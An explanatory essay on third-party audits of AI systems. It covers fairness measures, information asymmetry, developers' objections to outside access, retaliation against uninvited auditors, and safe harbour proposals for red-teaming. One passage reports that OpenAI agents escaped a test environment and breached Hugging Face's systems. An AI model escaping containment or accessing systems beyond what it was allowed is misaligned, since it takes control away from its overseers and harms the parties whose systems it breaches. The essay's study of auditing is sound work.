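# How large AI developers respond to third-party audits, and the conflict between inside knowledge and outside scrutiny

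## What an algorithmic audit is and what each side knows

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated standard, with a reported result. Auditors have examined software that ranks job applicants, scores that courts use to predict reoffending, face recognition, social media feeds and, more recently, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents. The name comes from social science field studies of discrimination. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) dates its formal use for algorithms to 2014, when researchers applied it to methods for detecting discrimination on online platforms.

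A system's developer usually knows it best and has the most to gain from a favorable audit. So when a developer rejects an outsider's finding, the objection may be well informed, self-serving, or both, and readers without the developer's data often cannot tell which.

People use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes aerospace audits as requiring independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the level where the fault would occur (a fault of the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft). Much of what is called AI auditing lacks independent oversight. The paper reviews 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model itself, and nearly two-thirds of them proposed a method instead of applying one. An audit also differs from an evaluation, which is any measurement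 of a system's properties. A benchmark score, for example, is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when someone qualified uses it to decide whether a claim holds or a standard is met, and reports the conclusion.

### Who audits, and on what terms

The usual typology sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the field with 152 respondents, adopts it from earlier work by Raji and others. In a first-party audit, the developer reviews its own system. Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring algorithm in 2018 after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. A second-party audit comes from a contractor or customer with a business tie to the developer, as when the consultancy ORCAA reviewed the products of HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. A third-party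 audit comes from a body with no stake in the result. The best-known example is the 2016 audit by ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, of COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts to predict whether a defendant would reoffend.

Researchers disagree about what separates a second-party auditor from a third-party one. Costanza-Chock and colleagues classify an auditor as a second party if it has any contract with the audited company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts an assessor under contract as a third party if conflicts of interest are controlled. The label matters commercially. The hiring-software company pymetrics funded an audit by academics, several of its employees co-wrote the resulting paper, and the company marketed the result as a "third-party audit". Many researchers in the field objected in an open letter. Asking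 whether the auditor has a stake in the verdict fits the cases better than asking whether it signed a contract. A body that signs an access agreement but gains nothing from the verdict is still a third party. Whether a fee by itself creates a stake is a separate question.

Audits also differ in whether the developer consented. An uninvited audit, done without consent, relies on public access, purchased access or data that the auditor collects. ProPublica's audit was uninvited, as are "sock puppet" audits, in which an auditor's programs pose as users of a platform to see what it shows them.

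In an agreed audit, a contract with the developer sets the terms of access, scope and publication. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation was carried out by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions settled beforehand, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

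A mandated audit is one that the law requires a system's developer or user to obtain. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. These employers may have bought the tool from someone else and may know little about how it works.

### What an auditor may have to judge

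Fairness has several measures, which can give conflicting results on the same data. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in a system's average prediction, or in its rate of favourable predictions. For a system f and two groups labelled A = 1 and A = 0, it is the absolute value of E[f(x) given A = 1] − E[f(x) given A = 0], where E stands for the average. This measure ignores whether the predictions came true, but the false positive rate and predictive value take that into account. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted trait whom the system flags as having it. Predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the trait.

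COMPAS shows how far these can diverge. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) uses the records ProPublica published from Broward County, Florida, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had classed 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants as high-risk. Among those who did, it had classed 28% of Black and 48% of white defendants as low-risk. Applied to 1,000 defendants in each group, these rates give the following counts.

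| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 510 | 390 |
| Flagged and reoffended | 367 | 203 |
| Flagged and did not reoffend | 221 | 140 |
| Share of the group flagged | 59% | 34% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Predictive value | 62% | 59% |
| Error rate | 36% | 33% |

The demographic parity gap is close to 25 percentage points, and the false positive rate for Black defendants is about twice the rate for white defendants. Yet a high-risk flag is correct nearly as often for one group as for the other. An auditor who reports predictive value and one who reports false positives will therefore reach opposite conclusions, even though both have calculated correctly, so the result of an audit depends heavily on who chose the measure and when.

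The last row, the error rate, measures performance. It is the share of all predictions that are wrong, and it can be low even for a useless system. If one payment in a hundred is fraudulent, a program that never flags anything has an error rate of 1%. The error rate also depends on the threshold, the score above which a case counts as flagged.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids both problems. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the trait gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Goyal and colleagues use it to grade detectors that look for lies in the replies of language models. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 would score the lie above the honest reply in nine pairs out of ten. AUROC does not measure whether the threshold in use is sensible, though that threshold affects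 the decisions people receive.

Safety is harder to quantify than fairness. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that regulators have codified some notions of fairness. The American four-fifths rule, for instance, treats a group's selection rate as suspect when it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. But much work on safety, they say, still relies on the principle that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

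A safety auditor also has to examine the company's conduct as well as the model, especially at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues explain that an auditor can be right about what they examined and still misjudge the danger. For example, a company may have good control of its public product but not of an internal tool with wider permissions. It may relax a filter the week after the test. Or it may guard its public interface well but its model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) badly, so a thief could steal the model and run it without any of the safeguards.

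The auditor asks who can approve a release, what happens when an employee raises a concern, and whether internal tests ran the way the company described them. In one early example, METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues place this review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose.

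### What the developer knows and what outsiders know

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. For example, the owner of a used car may know that its gearbox slips on cold mornings. The buyer sees clean paint and hears that the car runs well, which the owner of a good car would also say. Because the buyer can't tell a good car from a bad one, they offer a price between what the two are worth, which gives the owner of a good car a reason not to sell. A mechanic's inspection helps if the seller allows it and the mechanic can look under the bonnet.

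Like a seller, an AI developer knows more than outsiders about most technical matters. It knows what went into the training data and which groups are scarce in it. It also knows which version is running, what use it was intended for, and where the developer or its customers set the thresholds. The thresholds matter a good deal in a dispute, because an outsider who tests at one that no customer uses will count errors that don't occur in practice. The developer also holds its internal test results and its record of past failures. Brundage and colleagues list other things that only the company can show: versions of a model with the safety measures removed, logs of computing use, minutes of board meetings, and emails approving a release.

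Outsiders can go years without learning some of this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives an example from Facebook. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind its news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. A developer may also fail to examine the information it has, and Facebook itself did not detect the problem until 2019. Even a developer that knows what went into its system has to test how it behaves, because the same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness.

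In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, no first-party auditor reported lacking access to the data or technical parts of the system, while 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. Each group had only 11 to 16 people, so the percentages could easily shift with a larger sample. It is unsurprising that first-party auditors had better access, but many second-party auditors reported lacking it even though the developer was paying them.

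Outsiders may know the people a system affects. Users noticed that Twitter's photo-cropping software was biased, and the company later released the code for a public contest to find more such faults. Outsiders may also know the setting where a system is used. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) warns that a system can look fair in the laboratory but discriminate once staff start relying on it. ProPublica's audit was based on what happened to real defendants in one county over two years.

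Independent auditors use methods that the developer did not design around its own product, and they have less reason to share its assumptions. Those who work with several companies can also compare them, which an internal team can rarely do. Being an outsider does not guarantee these advantages. In the same 2022 survey, 41% of auditors said that involving the people most at risk was critical to their work, but only two could point to documentation that they had done it.

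How much of the developer's knowledge reaches an auditor depends on access. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal values or weights. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to crash-testing it and also examining every part. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer.

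Definitions of white-box access differ on whether it includes the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes it, while *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for code, documents, data and internal test results. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access. Companies that refuse to give more access cite trade secrets and privacy, and researchers have begun running experiments to measure what auditors would gain from it.

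Proposals for who should judge an AI system fall into three groups. The first leaves judgement mainly to the developer. The second lets outsiders audit a system without the developer's permission. In the third, the developer and auditor agree on the audit beforehand, and the auditor works with inside access. Some versions of the third use an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works within the company with access comparable to an employee's.

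## The developers' case for keeping the judgement inside

In submissions to regulators and in court, large developers argue for limits on what outsiders may see, though they rarely oppose outside judgement altogether. Together, those limits would leave most of the judgement to the companies themselves. Google sets out this position at length in *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, an undated policy paper. Google concedes that self-regulation is not enough and accepts periodic audits by independent professionals, but it wants them to audit "governance processes": whether a company set sensible goals for a system, whether anyone is responsible for meeting them, and whether problems come to light in time. The organisation that uses a system would assess that system's risks itself and keep the paperwork for regulators to see on request.

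An audit like that would catch a company in which nobody is responsible for fairness, but it could pass one that follows good procedures and still sells a biased product, so the reasons for stopping there matter. Developers have six, and most combine a claim that the outsider will get it wrong with a claim that the audit will hurt the firm. It helps to keep these claims apart, because the firm ought to accept some harms even when they are real.

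### Outsiders lack context and measure the wrong thing

An error rate means little to someone who doesn't know what the system is for and what it replaces. Google wants regulators to compare an AI system with the human process it would replace, not with perfection. In a medical crisis with too few qualified staff, a less accurate triage tool may still be worth using. For self-driving cars, Google suggests a stricter standard of far fewer accidents than human drivers have, because plenty of people can drive. An outsider who publishes only the triage tool's error rate leaves out the figure a hospital needs most, the error rate of the alternative. Northpointe objected to ProPublica's choice of measure for COMPAS, and Amazon objected to how outsiders tested Rekognition, its face-recognition software.

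This is a factual claim, so anyone with the data can check it by redoing the measurement the way the developer says it should be done. Its weak point is the assumption that the developer knows the context. Google says in its own paper that a supplier of general-purpose components is "in no position to conduct the risk assessment", because it cannot verify what customers do with them. Google compares such a supplier to a brickmaker, who can't predict every building the bricks will be used in. If that is right, the customer knows how a general-purpose model is being used, while the developer often knows as little about it as the auditor does.

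Outsiders can recognise some faults without inside knowledge such as design documents. In October 2023 Microsoft's news service republished a Guardian report about a woman's death and attached an automatically generated poll asking readers to guess how she had died. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, recount that the Guardian complained and Microsoft switched off such polls on all news articles.

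Where context does matter, the developer often has it and could share it. In those cases, the argument supports telling auditors more rather than keeping them out.

### Access exposes trade secrets

In its submission to the European Union's 2021 consultation on the draft AI Act, Google argued against opening up source code. It wrote that there would "always be better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than reading its source code, and gave "input/output auditing" as an example. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), who quote the submission in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call the claim unsubstantiated and treat it as lobbying to limit auditors to black-box access.

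Google's claim is partly right for modern neural networks. Source code describes how to train and run a model, but most of the model's behaviour comes from the weights that training produced. An auditor can easily learn less from reading the code than from running the model. But the claim compares only these two options and leaves out the weights, the training data and the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with black-box access can't test a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions in advance can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

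Cen and Alur give Google's view more support than that. They argue that evidence from queries is certain to come from the system being tested, and that auditors often don't need to see the whole training pipeline. But they treat black-box access as the minimum auditors should have, while Google's sentence comes closer to making it the maximum.

Google kept to the same preference afterwards. In a paper on the AI Act, Google (2023) argued that criteria such as computing power and training data "neglect the actual outputs or risk of a model", and that performance tests would be better. In July 2025 it agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Google also warned against demands to disclose trade secrets. A month earlier, two industry associations,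 DIGITALEUROPE (2025) and Germany's Bitkom (2025), had asked the EU to remove the AI Act's provisions on access to source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed a draft European Commission rule that would instead let the Commission's evaluators inspect model weights and have every level of access that a provider gives its own employees.

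A leaked training method could be worth a great deal to a rival, but the two sides dispute whether an auditor makes a leak more likely. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditors, who see confidential accounts under contract and face legal penalties if they misuse them. They suspect that employees are the bigger danger, since developers regularly try to recruit researchers from one another. But they admit that, without legal support, a laboratory may find it harder to hold an auditor to secrecy than a member of staff.

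According to Cen and Alur, California's consumer privacy law requires some businesses to submit regular risk assessments but states that they do not have to reveal trade secrets in them.

### Access exposes users' data or weakens security

The privacy argument deserves more sympathy than an ordinary complaint about cost, because a leaked medical record, unlike a leaked trade secret, hurts the patient rather than the firm. Google warns that giving outsiders access to training data could oblige a company to keep a central log of material that it would otherwise delete. Sharing the data might also break contracts with business clients, or infringe copyright if the company was allowed to keep only a temporary copy of a work. Disclosure could also make systems easier to game, since a spammer who learns how a filter scores messages can write messages that get past it.

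Outside access also carries a security risk. Casper and colleagues accept that greater remote access to a model could help an outsider reconstruct it, which is one reason they suggest that auditors with full access work on the developer's premises.

Google also argues that seeing the source code or individual users' data may do little to explain how a system works or why it makes its decisions. This is often true of source code but seems doubtful for data. Farley and Lansang imagine an insurer whose AI system charges more in certain parts of town. An auditor can find the pattern by submitting test applications, but has to look at the data to find the cause, which is old accident records from a time when those districts had unusually many young drivers. The example is hypothetical, but outdated data is a common problem, and an auditor without access to the data could have reported the high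 prices but not explained how to fix them.

The privacy argument is strongest when an audit needs records of individual people, as fairness audits often do. Even then, some of the developer's own staff can usually see the same records. Giving a few contracted auditors access adds some risk, though probably not much at a company with thousands of employees, and the developer can reduce it by removing names and sharing only the fields the test requires.

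### A written finding creates legal liability

A defect that a company knows about is usually worse in court than one it doesn't, because the other side can ask when the company found out and why it kept selling the product. In *Consultation on the inception impact assessment*, a comment on planned EU liability rules, Google objected to liability for problems that a company had "no awareness of or influence over" and pointed out that decades of effort have not rid software of bugs. Both points are reasonable. Together they give a company an almost entirely financial reason not to look for defects, since an audit can turn a bug that a court might excuse into one that the company knew about.

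*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, shows the cost in practice. Workday sells personnel software, including tools that compare job applicants with a vacancy. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through its platform and was rejected every time. He sued Workday itself, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability, and the case has since become nationwide. The main question is whether a software vendor is responsible for bias in hiring when its customers make the decisions. The plaintiffs argue that Workday is the employers' agent, or an employer itself. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

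The plaintiffs asked for the data, code and results from Workday's bias tests of its Candidate Skills Match tool. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she found the tests protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the tests were done to obtain legal advice, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had said publicly in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. She also rejected the plaintiffs' argument that Workday had waived it by showing some test data to an external auditor. In June District Judge Rita Lin called the decision "well-reasoned".

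So Workday could advertise that it tests for bias and keep the results from the people who say its product is biased. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, calls the ruling a "roadmap". It advises companies to have lawyers select the test data, to keep these tests separate from any they run for regulators, and never to cite good results in court unless they are ready to hand over the data behind them. This last point is a drawback for companies, because a vendor that tested its product and found no bias can't use the result to defend itself without disclosing the data.

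The ruling supports the developers' premise that holding findings is dangerous, but it weakens the conclusion that a firm must avoid testing. Although a firm can test privately, it can't keep an auditor's report confidential after publishing it, so the law favours internal testing over outside testing, regardless of which is more accurate.

Missing information has helped Workday as well. The Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in 2025 the plaintiffs asked for data showing which groups the people in Workday's bias evaluation belonged to, and that Workday answered that "no such data exists". Judge Beeler later found that Workday had no legal right to obtain its customers' applicant data on demand. Workday may be right on both points, but it now argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored most of the people who have joined the age claim, and that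 the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages.

Workday's knowledge counted against it when Judge Beeler ordered it to produce workforce records that it keeps under federal employment rules. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, and the records bear on what it knew about disparities between groups.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Lin let claims under California law go ahead in June 2026, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from the state. On 10 November Workday asked her to refuse class actions that could cover millions of applicants and to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*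 (2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. Workday argues, among other things, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that holds up, it is a fair criticism of inferring bias from rejections alone.

Casper and colleagues list liability as one reason developers restrict auditors' access when no law requires it. Farley and Lansang want governments to make audits compulsory. A bad finding would still cost a vendor just as much, but vendors could no longer gain an advantage over competitors by avoiding audits.

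### No agreed standard says what a pass is

The COMPAS figures show that two correct calculations from the same records can support opposite verdicts. If no standard sets the measure and the passing score, the auditor has to choose them, and the verdict will partly reflect the auditor's values. People who favour audits agree. Farley and Lansang count the lack of accepted standards among the main weaknesses of current auditing. The Council of the EU (2026) acknowledged that the technical standards for high-risk AI, such as hiring software, were late. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, then postponed the obligations for those systems.

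The argument applies just as much to the developer's verdict. Google holds that no set of fairness measures suits every case, and proposes that each organisation define its own goals, decide how far performance may vary between groups, and test the product against that target. An organisation that does this sets the standard by which its own product is judged. That standard reflects the organisation's values, and the organisation has more to gain from setting it low than an auditor with no stake in the result.

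Cen and Alur suggest making the choices visible by treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the system complies with the law, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to show otherwise. The auditor then sets a threshold for rejecting that presumption, which determines how often a compliant system would fail by chance. Choosing the threshold is still a value judgement, but the developer can dispute it before anyone has seen the results, when neither side knows which threshold would favour it.

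Auditors with different pass marks also place a burden on a firm, which may have to satisfy them all. A common standard would solve that, but industry has not always welcomed one. In 2025 Bitkom asked for a delay of at least 24 months to the high-risk requirements. In the same paper it listed "common specifications" among the provisions to remove. The Commission can write these rules itself when the official standards are missing or inadequate.

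### Audits are slow and systems change weekly

An auditor who spends two months on a model may publish a verdict on a version that nobody uses any more. This concern about accuracy is sound as far as it goes. Developers also object to delay. When Google agreed to sign the code of practice in 2025, it complained of "steps that slow approvals", according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. Google's policy paper proposes that a company repeat a risk assessment only after a significant change to what the product does. Security patches, bug fixes and "simple operational improvements" would not count. The EU's AI Act already has a similar rule, which calls for a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system.

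The developer's internal tests go out of date just as fast, so the argument supports quick, repeatable tests rather than inside judgement as such. Cen and Alur count repeatability as an advantage of black-box audits, because the test does not depend on how the system works inside and the auditor can run it again after every update at low cost. The complaint about speed applies more strongly to inspections of weights or company records, which are harder to repeat.

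Google's rule also depends on someone deciding which changes are significant, and the developer is the one who knows what changed. Farley and Lansang describe an imaginary supplier whose AI tool adds polls to news stories. The supplier bans slurs and certain other words from the polls, believes this solves the problem, and never tests the tool again, partly because the polls attract so many readers. Later the tool attaches a cruel poll to a report of a woman's death. Under a rule like Google's, the supplier could have treated the word ban as a simple improvement, because it looks like one.

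## The case for audits that need no permission

A rule like Google's lets the developer decide when its own product needs another review. Journalists, civil-rights lawyers and academics have exposed some of the best-known faults in AI systems, often without asking the developer first, and many of them think outside scrutiny should never depend on the developer's consent. Their argument has four steps.

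1. A developer chooses what to test in its own product and what to publish about it.
2. The harm often falls on people who are not its customers and whom it rarely hears from.
3. A developer can turn away an auditor who needs its permission, or steer the audit towards comfortable questions.
4. So some auditors must be able to act alone.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares AI auditing with older kinds of audit, such as those of company accounts and nursing homes. It argues that internal auditors tend to pick problems that are easy to measure. Critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of concentrating on fairness, which can be measured with formulas, and neglecting privacy, misinformation and whether the product works. Staff who raise harder questions can get into trouble. According to the paper, Google dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing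 criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products.

A company that makes policing software listens to police departments because they are its customers, but it doesn't hear from the residents they police, who may want something quite different. Complaints fill this gap unevenly. Raji and colleagues cite research in which people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems to city hotlines, but early complaints to the American consumer finance regulator, if anything, came more from minority neighbourhoods.

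There is also good evidence that companies steer the audits they permit. When ORCAA audited HireVue, it reviewed the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently test the company's data or models. Readers of the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The academics who audited pymetrics let the company help frame their questions. Asking permission also gives the company warning. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. Facebook said it would stop discriminating in job and housing adverts, and it took repeated audits to reveal that it had not.

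The last step of this argument is the weakest. If the problem is that developers can refuse an auditor, a law could require them to accept one, and auditors would not have to act alone. Raji and colleagues lean this way themselves, favouring an oversight board that would vet AI auditors and set the scope of their work. Every established audit system they surveyed gives auditors some access to confidential information, whereas an auditor acting alone usually has only black-box access.

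The argument therefore also depends on official auditors missing things that uninvited ones catch. There is at least one strong example of this. The US standards agency NIST tested face-recognition software for years but measured differences between demographic groups only after the uninvited Gender Shades audit. It then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. This is a good reason to keep uninvited audits alongside mandated ones, but not to rely on uninvited audits alone.

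### What developers have done to uninvited auditors

In 2020 researchers at New York University began studying political advertising on Facebook through the Ad Observatory project. According to CPO Magazine, about 6,500 volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the adverts they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they saw them. Facebook warned the team before the launch that collecting data this way would break its terms. In October it sent a formal letter giving the team 45 days to stop, and in early August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts.

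Clark (2021), a product director at Facebook, gave the company's reasons for the ban in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. Clark said that the extension collected data about people who had neither installed it nor agreed to it, and that the researchers had turned down a data set on election adverts that Facebook considered more comprehensive than their own. Clark also cited the company's privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator. But Laura Edelson, who led the research, said the ban came hours after the team told Facebook that it was studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol (quoted in Flux, 2021). More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got data through the project also lost it.

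Facebook's appeal to the settlement failed within days. Levine (2021), the FTC's acting head of consumer protection, told Mark Zuckerberg in the letter *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* that the settlement allows exceptions for good-faith research, and noted that Facebook had since admitted its mistake. In *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts*, the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented two of the researchers, asked the company to reverse the ban.

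Facebook's privacy complaint has more merit. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* grants that the extension added some risk. But so does every other outside use of Facebook's data, and Facebook approves businesses and developers for access that academics cannot get. The data set Facebook offered could not have replaced the extension. Researchers can check whether Facebook's records are complete by collecting adverts from volunteers' screens, but not by using records that Facebook supplies.

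X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, instead sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023 for breach of contract, among other claims. The centre, a non-profit that reports on hate and misinformation online, had estimated that February that ten accounts reinstated under Elon Musk would earn the platform up to $19 million a year in advertising. It had collected their posts with an automated tool, a practice known as scraping, which the platform's terms forbid without consent. X also alleges that the centre borrowed another organisation's login to a commercial service that analyses posts. X put its losses from departing advertisers at tens of millions of dollars or more.

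Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024. His order in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc* (2024) states that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He relied on a California law against lawsuits meant to silence public debate, and Fortune (2024) reported that he did not let X amend its complaint. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses Elon Musk’s lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024) quotes Breyer as writing that X "wishes to have it both ways". X had asked for damages for the harm to its reputation without suing for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

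X appealed and argues that the case concerns data security, not speech, according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that at a hearing in autumn 2026, one appeal judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

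Even an auditor who wins such a case must first pay to defend it. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that X has also sued, says it has spent millions of dollars on the fight, and Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that an appeals court has let X proceed with its suits against the group in Ireland and Singapore. In November 2023, while the suit against the centre was pending, a news report said that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear of being sued.

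Developers of chatbots and image generators can easily stop an outside audit by closing the auditor's account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that anyone can read a public post on social media, but testing a commercial model usually takes an account, and nobody else sees the output. They report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing public-interest research, Midjourney most often. It repeatedly banned Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper, who had shown that its image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". The paper withholds most of the other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't judge how many there were or whether the suspensions were justified.

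Longpre and colleagues also report that the risk leads some researchers to choose milder tests, for example of text instead of images, or to show a serious flaw only to close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal talks among the authors and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone the risk had already scared off.

### Whether breaking the terms of service is a crime

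American auditors have also feared prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access, and for years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service counted as either.

Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether hiring websites discriminate by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs, and compare how the sites ranked the candidates. The sites' terms forbid fake accounts, but the test needs them so that the researchers can control how the candidates differ. In June 2016 they and others challenged the law with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr* (2016) argues that enforcing anti-discrimination law requires testers of this kind.

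The researchers got most of what they wanted in March 2020, when the federal district court in Washington, D.C., held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Their plans were therefore lawful under the Act, so the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research.

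In June 2021 the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly, in *Van Buren v. United States*. The Heritage Foundation's *High Court Got It Right in Van Buren v. U.S* (2021) explains that the provision applies to users who bypass a restriction to enter a part of a system that is off limits to them. But *Van Buren is a Victory Against Overbroad Interpretations of the CFAA* (2021) notes that the Court left open whether a contract or written policy can count as such a restriction. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an appeals court had found that breaching Facebook's terms did not by itself violate the Act, but that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter did. Facebook sent the New York University team such a letter, so this unresolved question matters to auditors.

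Two later developments have lowered the risk further. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not necessarily cover all research on AI, a lawyer at the security firm HackerOne said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that in summer 2026 an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to win a hacking claim against Perplexity, whose AI tool shops on Amazon for its users. That was a commercial dispute, but the ruling may help auditors whose software works through volunteers' accounts.

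An American auditor who breaks a website's terms now has much less reason to fear prison than a lawsuit or a ban.

### How a safe harbour would work

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith auditors from these two threats. Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to make two voluntary promises, one legal and one technical.

The legal promise is not to sue. The company would treat the research as authorised under the hacking law, waive the terms of service that forbid it, and give up claims under copyright law for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith. Under the technical promise, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account, offer an appeal if it did, and restore the account if the research proved legitimate.

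Anyone could qualify, with or without a university post, because protection depends on how researchers behave. They must stay within the systems open to testing, avoid harming users, and stop and delete the data if they come across other people's private information. They must report a flaw promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days so the company can fix it, after which they can publish. The protection would cover tests for any flaw, including attempts to make a model produce output that its usage policy bans. But a company can't waive the criminal law, so someone who gets an image generator to produce illegal pictures may still have committed a crime.

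Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the only judge of what counts as good faith, since a company that can withdraw protection from a critic has promised very little. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that judgment.

Adoption has been limited. By March 2024 several large developers had safe harbours, but mostly for conventional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though its authors found the scope ambiguous. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., 2025) found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection.

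In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support them if third parties sue them. HackerOne listed Anthropic among its customers but named no company that had adopted the new terms. Anthropic's own disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, covers people who test "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and do only the minimum needed to prove it exists. A large study of bias in a chatbot's answers would not fit that description well. OpenAI's partial extension in 2024 therefore remains the clearest case of a frontier developer adopting any of the proposal.

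### Attackers and rivals

A legal promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules doesn't protect attackers who break them, because a company decides whether to sue after the event, when it can check what the person did. Developers would therefore have a weak objection if they replied that their terms exist to stop criminals and that an exception for researchers gives every criminal a cover story. Longpre and colleagues argue that strict terms deter honest researchers from investigating flaws that criminals continue to exploit.

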